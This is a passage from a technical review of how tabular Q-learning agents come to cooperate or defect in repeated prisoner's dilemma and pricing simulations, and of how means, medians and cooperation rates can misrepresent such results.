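Here v is the variance of a single error, and π is the probability that a round uses the entry. The typical random movement therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. In the running example, both players hold WSLS at α = ε = 0.1. If the victim of an accidental defection updates every round, the accident lowers its estimate for cooperating after joint cooperation by 0.104. In a batch of 64 rounds, about 50 rounds use that entry, so one extra accident lowers the estimate by only about 0.002.

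Geng and colleagues tested the effect of batch size in a one-shot stag hunt with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. They used self-play and started from defection. Small batches moved to cooperation quickly, while large ones stayed in defection. Their approximation for rare exploration and large batches explains the asymmetry:

- The rate of switching from cooperation to defection is proportional to exp[−B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)], which is exp(−40B) at α = 0.1.
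- The rate of switching from defection to cooperation is proportional to exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)], which is exp(−0.625B).

Noise makes learners more likely to switch in either direction, but in this experiment they leave defection much more easily than cooperation. The formulas don't apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They favour cooperation only if R + S is larger than T + P, which is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. The experiment is therefore evidence that noise can move learners out of an equilibrium, and the comparison by Barfuss and Meylahn is more direct evidence that this increases cooperation in the repeated game.

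Exploration can also promote cooperation without random jumps between equilibria. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' actions also change their environment. The learners store the probability of each action and receive a bonus for varying their choices. With an intermediate bonus, learners moved toward cooperation from every starting point, because the bonus weakened strong preferences for defection and so helped preserve the environment. The result depends on this environmental feedback, which the ordinary repeated game doesn't have.

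### When exploration fades

Many pricing simulations gradually phase out exploration, and their learners often respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices before returning to high ones. Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024) object that this apparent reward and punishment may be a by-product of exploration ending. Even if one learner punishes defection, the other may cooperate only because it stopped exploring while it still underestimated the value of defecting.

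The running example shows how cooperation can arise this way without any punishment. Suppose two learners have no memory at all, so each stores only one value for cooperating and one for defecting. They first play completely at random for a long time, which gives both learners values of about 2.0 for cooperating and 2.2 for defecting. Exploration then stops. With α = 0.1:

1. Both learners defect, and each earns 0.1 per round. After five rounds, the estimate for defecting has fallen from 2.2 to 1.99.
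2. Both now prefer to cooperate. Each earns 0.7 per round, and the estimate for cooperating rises towards 2.8.
3. Neither learner ever defects again, so neither finds out that a single defection would earn 1.

Lambin approximates fading exploration with the same two phases, fully random play followed by no exploration. The example also depends on the learners exploring at the same time. Xu and Zhao report Lambin's finding that prices converge to the competitive level if an established firm stops exploring before a competitor enters the market and only the new firm explores afterwards.

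Meylahn and Schäfer present their work as a response to this objection. Their learners never stop exploring, so no false estimate can become permanent. Cooperative profiles still dominate in about a quarter of their games at α = ε = 0.1, which is good evidence that cooperation does not require exploration to fade.

It is weaker evidence that punishment sustains the cooperation, because the cooperative total includes always cooperate (ALLC) and CDDD, which are not equilibria, as well as WSLS. The objection may therefore still be right about particular pricing simulations. Meylahn and Schäfer also say that cooperating most of the time does not yet amount to algorithmic collusion, since firms would first need an incentive to choose these algorithms.

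### Longer memory

Each additional round of memory multiplies the size of the Q-table by four. A learner stores 8 values with one round of memory, 32 with two and 128 with three. Each value then gets fewer updates on average, so learning takes longer.

Kasberger and colleagues trained learners with two and three rounds of memory and found that most of the strategies they acquired still used only the last round. One reason may be that a longer memory doesn't help against an opponent that responds only to the last round, since that round is enough to predict the opponent's next move. Once both learners respond only to the last round, neither gains by using earlier ones.

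The finding is less certain for three rounds of memory, where the estimated strategies fit the learners' moves poorly at some payoffs. Longer memory can also help against more varied opponents. Zheng and colleagues describe a study by Su and colleagues in which reinforcement learning produced "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", a strategy with two rounds of memory that beat most known strategies in pairwise play.

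The outcome depends on what a learner remembers as well as how far back it remembers. In some early studies, the state contained only the learner's own last move. A learner with this state cannot play WSLS, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because all three depend on what the other player did.

### No memory

A learner without memory has only two strategies, always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD), so none of the conditional profiles exist. Cooperation can still appear in irregular cycles.

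In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza give each player two dollars to keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. The payoffs are T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. In simulations with α = 0.05, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and optimistic starting values, the learners settled on defection only when g was low. At higher g, they spent much of their time cooperating.

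The cycles work the same way as the return to ALLC described in the section on that strategy. Joint defection quickly lowers each learner's estimate of the value of defecting, while its estimate for cooperating stays high because it is rarely updated. Banchio and Mantegazza call the resulting link between the two learners' estimates "spontaneous coupling".

They analyse the cycles by letting the updates become very small and very frequent, which turns the random process into a smooth one. If both learners start with equal tables, the cooperative cycles can persist when

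ε < 1 − √[(2 − g) / g].

The game is a donation game with benefit g and cost 2 − g. Geng and colleagues derive the same threshold as 1 − √(c/b), where b is the benefit and c is the cost. For b = 2 and c = 1, they calculate that the learners prefer cooperation 99% of the time at ε = 0.01, 94% at ε = 0.1 and 74% at ε = 0.25. Above ε = 0.29, only defection remains.

Even below the threshold, the cycles occur only if the learners' starting values are high enough. Learners whose values start too low end up in joint defection and, in the smooth approximation, never leave it. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) examines learners without memory that start from defection and calls such situations "Q-traps". In ordinary Q-learning, learners can escape, but usually only if both try cooperating at the same time.

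In the running example at α = ε = 0.1, learners in joint defection value defecting at about 0.58 and cooperating at about 0.47. If both happen to cooperate in the same round, their estimate for cooperating rises to 0.54. A second joint attempt raises it to 0.60, and both players then prefer to cooperate. But most attempts at cooperation come from one player alone, and these lower the estimate again. Two joint attempts with no solo attempt between them occur only about once in 15,600 rounds.

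Compte then lets each player add a fixed bias towards or against cooperation before comparing the two estimates. A moderate bias towards cooperation can benefit the player who adopts it because it makes the trap less likely and shorter. A very strong bias would not last, because an ordinary Q-learner would learn to exploit such a player.

### Why cooperation without memory is slow to disappear

Xu and Zhao prove that, at a fixed learning rate, joint defection takes over in the long run as constant exploration becomes rarer. The cooperative cycles, which this theorem seems to contradict, come from a different limit, in which Banchio and Mantegazza fix the exploration rate and let the size of the updates shrink to zero.

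Agents settle into joint defection in the second case because it is harder to leave than joint cooperation. A single exploratory move can start a path out of joint cooperation, but leaving the most stable form of joint defection takes at least two exploratory moves at once. If the probability of exploring is one in 100,000, two exploratory moves at once are about 100,000 times as rare as one.

Dolgopolov (2024) studied this question for the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0. According to Xu and Zhao, he found that cooperation can survive in the long run, under certain conditions, if learners explore by the Boltzmann rule. Under that rule, a learner rarely tries actions that it rates much lower than its preferred one. Two learners that both rate defection very low therefore seldom try it and seldom discover that it earns a higher reward.

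The title of Xu and Zhao's paper describes cooperation without memory as "sure to fail, slow to fall". They model the slowness as a random walk of L steps towards lasting defection. After each exploration, the pair moves one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, or stays where it is. For L = 20, their formula gives these expected times:

| p | q | Expected number of explorations |
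|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 840 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 99,500 |

The backward steps come from the update rule. When a learner explores a poor action, the target still includes the value of its best action, which can raise the poor action's estimate too far. Higher discount factors strengthen this effect and lengthen the walk. The same effect occurs in the prisoner's dilemma when the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is close to the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T), because defection then gains so little that it is almost an unprofitable action.

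The simulation results differ from the smooth approximation's predictions in several ways. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99 and a learning rate of α = 0.05, reducing the exploration rate ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 lowers cooperation for g up to 1.6, although the approximation predicts an increase. Lowering δ also reduces cooperation at these values of g, while the approximation predicts no effect. With ε = 0.00001, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the g needed for cooperation from about 1.6 to about 1.8. At the lower learning rate, pairs eventually reach joint defection even at g = 1.87, where T is only 7% larger than R if the payoffs are rescaled so that S = 0.

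In these simulations, slower learning makes cooperation harder to sustain when agents have no memory, but tends to help when they remember one round. A plausible explanation is that slower learning makes the agents' value estimates more accurate. Without memory, defection is always the better action, so accurate estimates favour it. With one round of memory and a partner that plays win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), a patient enough learner does better by cooperating after joint cooperation, and accurate estimates help it keep doing so.

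## What means, medians and cooperation rates hide

The profile shares and boundaries in the previous sections are averages over neighbouring settings, repeated runs or the rounds of a run. An average describes outcomes poorly when they cluster at two extremes, as they often do for pairs of Q-learners. Nearly every game may end in a cooperative profile at one setting and almost none at a similar one.

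### Two maps of the same simulations

Schaefer maps both the median and the mean share of cooperative profiles. The medians show a clean frontier between defection and cooperation. The means also show cooperation close to the grim trigger threshold, on the side of the frontier where his formula predicts defection.

Each point on these maps takes two steps to calculate:

1. A setting is one combination of δ, r, s, α and ε. Schaefer plays 100 games at each setting and records the share that end in a cooperative profile.
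2. He places every setting on a plane. One axis is the distance from the grim trigger threshold, and the other is the kinetic log-ratio minus its value at the frontier. He rescales the axes to run from 0 to 1 and takes the median or mean share of all settings within 0.05 of a given point.

The map combines all 100 pairs of α and ε, so neighbouring settings can have different payoffs and very different learners. The sum δ + r rises in steps of 0.05, so each neighbourhood covers essentially one value of it. Ten combinations of δ and r give the middle value, 1.5, but only δ = r = 0.525 gives the lowest, 1.05, so neighbouring settings close to the threshold differ mainly in their learners.

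The unexpected cooperation arises at low learning rates. Suppose the cooperative share were 0.95 at the two lowest of the ten learning rates and zero at the other eight. The median would be 0 and the mean 0.19, so a map of medians would show no cooperation and a map of means would show a little. Neither map would show that the outcome depends on the learning rate.

Schaefer discloses the exception by marking these settings in grey in a scatter plot and giving the mean cooperative share by learning rate in an appendix. The exception didn't affect his estimates of K(α), which use only games far from the threshold.

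It is unclear what these pairs are doing. In each of the three main cooperative profiles, both learners hold the same strategy, so the unexplained pairs may hold two different ones. Some may not be cooperating in the ordinary sense. A win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) player paired with a constant defector, a case discussed in the section on definitions, passes Schaefer's test under one wording, although the two never cooperate jointly unless one of them explores. Exploitative profiles are also common in the same region. A count of the individual profiles would show which strategies these pairs hold.

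### Twenty settings and three averages

Suppose a neighbourhood contains 20 settings. Twelve have a cooperative share of 0, and eight have a share of 0.95.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0 |
| Mean | 0.38 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.285 |
| Settings with a share above one half | 8 of 20 |

The median equals the share of games that ended in cooperation in twelve of the twenty settings, but it doesn't show what happened in the other eight. The mean doesn't match the share in any setting. If each setting has 100 games, the mean is the share of all games that ended in cooperation, 760 of 2,000.

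The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a replacement for both the mean and the median. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in 2021 because it is less sensitive to outliers. In this example it averages seven zeros and three values of 0.95, and the result, 0.285, doesn't describe any setting either.

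Dropping outliers can also remove the finding. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of DQN, a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. In one simple task, a few DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every attempt. An interquartile mean would ignore these agents, although a user would want to know about them. The interquartile mean would also be 0 in the example with two cooperative learning rates out of ten.

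Medians have a further problem when the split is nearly even. With 21 settings, changing one of them can move the median from one extreme to the other:

| Settings at 0 | Settings at 0.95 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A map of medians can therefore show a sharp line where the change is gradual. If the fraction of cooperative settings rises steadily from none to all, the mean rises steadily too, but the median stays at 0 until the fraction reaches one half and then jumps. This effect doesn't fully explain Schaefer's frontier. Far from the threshold, his scatter plot of individual settings also rises steeply, and the mean share of mutual WSLS begins to rise at the frontier too. Nearer the threshold, the median map probably makes the change look sharper than it is.

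The mean is the right summary of the total amount of cooperation if the settings are weighted correctly. Schaefer's grid weights every learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 equally, regardless of how often programmers choose each one. The median describes a typical setting well when the values form a single cluster, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. When the values form two clusters, it is better to report the size and location of each.

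### Average effects that change sign

An average effect can also depend on which settings are averaged. In the 2024 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues estimate how longer memory affects the cooperation rate. At their main learning settings, two rounds of memory lower it by 3.1 percentage points compared with one round, and three rounds lower it by 6.9. Over all their learning settings, two rounds raise it by 1.2 points and three rounds by 0.2. The estimates are precise, since they come from 36,000 and 900,000 runs, but they average over different settings.

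The learning rate's average effect on cooperation can be the opposite of its effect in a particular game. On average over all games and settings, raising α by 0.1 lowers cooperation by about 0.8 percentage points. But for R = 40, δ = 0.9 and one round of memory, reducing α from 0.15 to 0.05 lowers cooperation from about 40% to 16%. Much longer exploration also halves the cooperation rate in this game, although its average effect over all games is positive. Kasberger and colleagues call these effects ambiguous for any given game.

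### When runs of one setting disagree

Runs can also split into two groups when every parameter is the same. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to develop new learning algorithms, reports an example from MountainCar, a standard test. A run either reaches the goal, with a score of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. The same learning program averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten, because two of the three runs in the first sample happened to fail. If the true failure rate is 20%, as in the ten runs, about one in ten three-run samples will contain at least two failures. The count of successes is easier to interpret than the average. The program succeeded in eight of ten runs, and an older algorithm succeeded in none.

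Reinforcement learning results often don't follow a bell curve, so a mean and standard deviation can misrepresent them. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two widely used algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve, and many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks. In one task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, yet the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the failures. For example, if 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score 1, the band extends from 0.24 to 1.16, so it leaves out every failure and includes impossible scores.

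A confidence interval is even less suited to showing how runs differ, because it describes uncertainty about the mean. Suppose two studies each measure the share of time that pairs spend in WSLS over 1,000 runs. In the first, every run is between 48% and 52%, while in the second, half the runs are at 2% and half at 98%. Both means are 50%, and the second study's 95% confidence interval extends only about three points either side. Adding more runs would narrow the interval, but the runs would still be just as far apart.

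Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval for this purpose, a range that contains a stated proportion of all possible runs with a stated level of confidence. This interval requires more runs than most studies use. A study needs 46 independent runs to have 95% confidence that the range between its lowest and highest runs contains 90% of all possible runs. With ten runs, the confidence is 26%.

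Meylahn and Schäfer average ten runs per setting. Where pairs of agents rarely change profile, that average may describe none of the runs, like the 50% in the second study. Their maps show only the average, so readers need the separate test for slow mixing to judge where this is likely.

### What a joint-cooperation rate hides

Many studies summarise play by how often players cooperate. For Q-learners that keep exploring, even a pair that holds one strategy throughout has a rate that depends on the exploration rate:

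| Both play | Joint cooperation at ε = 0.1 | Joint cooperation at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 90% | 81% |
| WSLS | 82% | 67% |
| CDDD (alternation) | 43% | 37% |
| Always defect (ALLD) | 0.25% | 1% |

If joint cooperation falls from 82% to 67% when exploration doubles, the learners may still be using win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) throughout, with random exploratory moves interrupting cooperation more often.

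A joint cooperation rate of 43% at ε = 0.1 is ambiguous in another way. It could come from a pair that alternates throughout, or from one that plays WSLS for about 52% of the rounds and ALLD for the rest. In either case, both players defect in 47.5% of the rounds and one defects alone in the remaining 9.5%. The pairs therefore also earn the same average payoff, 0.396 per round in the running example, so neither joint defection rates nor profits can distinguish them.

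The order of the rounds does distinguish the two pairs. After a round of joint cooperation, the alternating pair cooperates jointly again only 0.25% of the time. The other pair does so about 90% of the time, because nearly all of its joint cooperation happens while it plays WSLS. Reporting how often joint cooperation is repeated in the next round therefore adds information missing from any overall rate.

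In simulations by Kasberger and colleagues, cooperation generally rises with the discount factor δ, but at R = 48 it falls when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The cooperation rate alone does not show which strategies changed. Among learners with one round of memory, the share that always defect hardly changes, but more learners play CDDD, and two CDDD players cooperate in only half the rounds.

### Three definitions applied to the same runs

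Meylahn and Schäfer show how much the definition of cooperation matters by testing their boundary formula against three definitions based on what the learners do, regardless of the strategies they hold. A setting counts as cooperative if:

- joint cooperation takes up at least half of all rounds,
- joint cooperation takes up more than half of the share it would have under mutual WSLS, or
- joint defection takes up less than half of all rounds.

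The second definition allows for the fact that WSLS players who explore don't always cooperate. It lowers the required share of joint cooperation to 41% at ε = 0.1 and 33% at ε = 0.2. The next table applies the definitions to pairs that hold their strategies throughout, at ε = 0.1:

| Pair | Joint cooperation | Joint defection | First definition | Second definition | Third definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
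| ALLC, both | 90% | 0.25% | Cooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative |
| WSLS, both | 82% | 9% | Cooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative |
| WSLS with ALLC | 47.5% | 2.5% | Not cooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative |
| CDDD, both | 43% | 47.5% | Not cooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative |
| Tit-for-tat, both | 25% | 25% | Not cooperative | Not cooperative | Cooperative |
| Grim trigger, both | 2.5% | 88% | Not cooperative | Not cooperative | Not cooperative |

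The third row is the most troubling because a WSLS player exploits an ALLC player in 47.5% of all rounds, but the pair still counts as cooperative under two of the three definitions.

The formula's macro F1 score is 0.6 to 0.7 under the first definition, 0.7 to 0.9 under the second and about 0.95 under the third. The runs and the formula are the same in all three tests, so only the definitions explain the differences. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the formula is best at finding where joint defection stops dominating and less reliable at finding where joint cooperation starts to dominate. This seems right, so the 0.95 score doesn't show that the formula predicts steady cooperation accurately.

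The first definition becomes stricter as exploration increases. A pair that divides its time between WSLS and ALLD must spend 61% of it in WSLS to reach 50% joint cooperation at ε = 0.1, and 75% at ε = 0.2. The second definition requires about half in both cases, which is closer to what the formula is meant to predict. Adjusting for exploration in this way is reasonable for testing the theory, but it would be odd for measuring harm to customers, who care how often prices are actually high.

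### The time outside the five tracked profiles

Meylahn and Schäfer's main score uses profiles instead of moves and counts only the five profiles they track:

rescaled share = time in the profile / time in all five tracked profiles

Suppose a pair of agents spends 20% of its time in WSLS, 30% in ALLD and 50% in untracked profiles. Rescaling the two tracked shares to total 100% gives 40% for WSLS and 60% for ALLD, so defection appears to dominate. But if most of the untracked time is spent in cooperative profiles, the pair may cooperate most of the time.

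The untracked part is usually smaller than this. Coverage averages 90% at α = ε = 0.1 and 77% at α = ε = 0.2, but it varies widely across settings, with standard deviations of 14 and 26 percentage points. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so both distributions must be skewed, with some settings far below the average. At α = ε = 0.2, at least one setting must have coverage below 48%.

Rescaling matters most when cooperation and defection are close to balanced. With 77% coverage, if the rescaled cooperative share is between 35% and 65%, either cooperation or defection could have the majority, depending on the untracked profiles. With 90% coverage, that range narrows to 44% to 56%.

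The share of rounds in which only one player defects gives some information about the untracked profiles. In all five tracked profiles, both players always intend the same move, so such rounds occur only by accident and make up exactly 9.5% of rounds at ε = 0.1. Any excess must come from untracked profiles. If the share were 20%, for example, untracked profiles would make up at least 13% of all rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer find that these unequal rounds are most common near the boundary and on its cooperative side, which is also where untracked profiles could change the classification.

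However, the rescaling probably does not explain the formula's success. The formula scores even higher under the definition based on joint defection, which uses every round regardless of the pair's profile.

### Comparing learners with people

Schaefer compares his simulations with laboratory experiments in which people played 24 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once people have some experience, the correlation between their cooperation and that of Q-learners is consistently above 0.8. This is good evidence that similar conditions favour cooperation in both groups, though the two may cooperate in different ways.

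Schaefer measures cooperation differently for people and learners. For people, he uses the share who cooperate in the first round of their seventh game. For learners, he uses the mean share of cooperative profiles in the 100 simulated settings nearest to the experiment, judged by their distance from the grim trigger threshold and the kinetic log-ratio. A person who plays grim trigger cooperates in the first round and so counts as cooperative, but two learners that hold grim trigger fail Definition 1 and count as uncooperative. If everyone in both groups used grim trigger, the rates would be 100% for people and 0% for learners.

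The correlation changes little when all rounds are used for people, and it remains high when learners start from pessimistic values. But a correlation doesn't measure differences in level, so it would be 1 even if people cooperated exactly 30 percentage points more than learners in every game.

Schaefer also uses these experiments to test the kinetic log-ratio against the simpler rule that the tipping point p* should be below one half. With the adjustment for exploration set to zero, their predictions differ for only one game. Fewer than half of the 20 people in that game cooperated, as the log-ratio predicts, but Schaefer acknowledges that one game is not enough to decide between the two rules.

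To compare strategies directly, Kasberger and colleagues ran new experiments with 240 people and estimated the participants' strategies from their moves. The next table compares these estimates with the strategies of learners that remember one round. The figures for people include longer-memory variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

| R | δ | People: tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Learners: tit-for-tat | Learners: WSLS or CDDD | Cooperation rate, people minus learners |
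|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 83% | 7% | 26% | 41 points |
| 48 | 0.9 | 86% | 8% | 72% | 23 points |
| 40 | 0.95 | 95% | 19% | 27% | 27 points |
| 48 | 0.95 | 93% | 6% | 74% | 28 points |

Learners seldom or never cooperate using the strategies that people mostly use. They favour WSLS and CDDD, which are rare among people. This difference would matter after a mistake, because WSLS pairs recover from it and grim trigger pairs do not.

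Learners and people can cooperate at almost the same rate and still use different strategies. With much longer exploration, the gap in cooperation at δ = 0.95 nearly disappears, with learners cooperating 2 points more than people at R = 40 and 4 points more at R = 48. But as exploration lengthens in these favourable games, WSLS and its variants become the learners' most common strategies, so the learners have not moved closer to grim trigger.

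The 41-point gap at R = 40 and δ = 0.9 is not statistically significant, while the 2-point gap is significant at the 0.1% level. This can happen because the Mann–Whitney test, which Kasberger and colleagues use, compares ranks instead of means, and the learners' results probably cluster at the extremes. Suppose every group of people cooperates 80% of the time, while 40% of learner pairs always cooperate and the rest never do. The means are 80% and 40%, but a random learner pair still has a higher rate than a random group of people in 40% of comparisons, which is not far from even. If 80% of learner pairs always cooperate, the means are equal, but the learners have the higher rate in 80% of comparisons, so the test can detect a difference that the means don't show.

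Kasberger and colleagues also had two copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 play each other. The model cooperated about 75% to 80% of the time whatever the values of R and δ. In a game where people also cooperate at about this rate, the two rates would look the same. Only a comparison across several games shows that people, unlike the model, respond to the payoffs.

### What studies should report

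For learners with one round of memory, a count of all 256 profiles at every setting would be the most useful thing to publish. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that a record of prices follows one path through a policy and doesn't show how the algorithms would respond off that path. In the prisoner's dilemma, a profile specifies all of these responses. With the counts, a reader could apply either wording of Schaefer's test, include or exclude grim trigger, and see which profiles produce the unexplained cooperation at low learning rates. For Schaefer's 150,000 settings, the counts would come to about 38 million numbers, which would fit in a manageable file.

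A printed paper needs a shorter summary, which can give the shares of the main profiles before any rescaling and group everything else in a separate category. If it includes a rescaled share, it should also give the coverage for that setting, because average coverage over thousands of settings is a poor guide to any one of them.

Results also need to be reported separately for each learning rate and exploration rate, at least near the boundary between defection and cooperation. Schaefer reports the total cooperative share this way, but not the individual profiles. His maps of WSLS, ALLC and alternation therefore don't show whether two profiles occur at the same settings or each dominates at different ones.

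Showing individual runs is the simplest way to reveal a split. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting every run and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. They also propose measuring spread by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This is usually better than a standard deviation for results like these, but it barely distinguishes an even spread from a split. The distance is 0.9 for runs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 1 for runs split between those two values, whereas a histogram shows the difference.

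For learners that never stop exploring, the share of time spent in each profile should be reported with the average length of a stay. Two pairs can have the same shares even if one changes profile every thousand rounds and the other every ten million. If each pair were two firms setting prices, a customer who bought from them for a month might see a mixture of high and low prices from the first pair but only high or only low prices from the second.

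The rarer an outcome is, the more runs a study needs to detect it. Patterson and colleagues describe a task in which about 5% of DQN agents perform very badly, so a sample of ten agents has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Schaefer's 100 games would almost certainly include an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs, but they would have a 37% chance of missing one that occurs in 1%. The 1,000 runs that Kasberger and colleagues use would almost certainly include the 1% outcome too.
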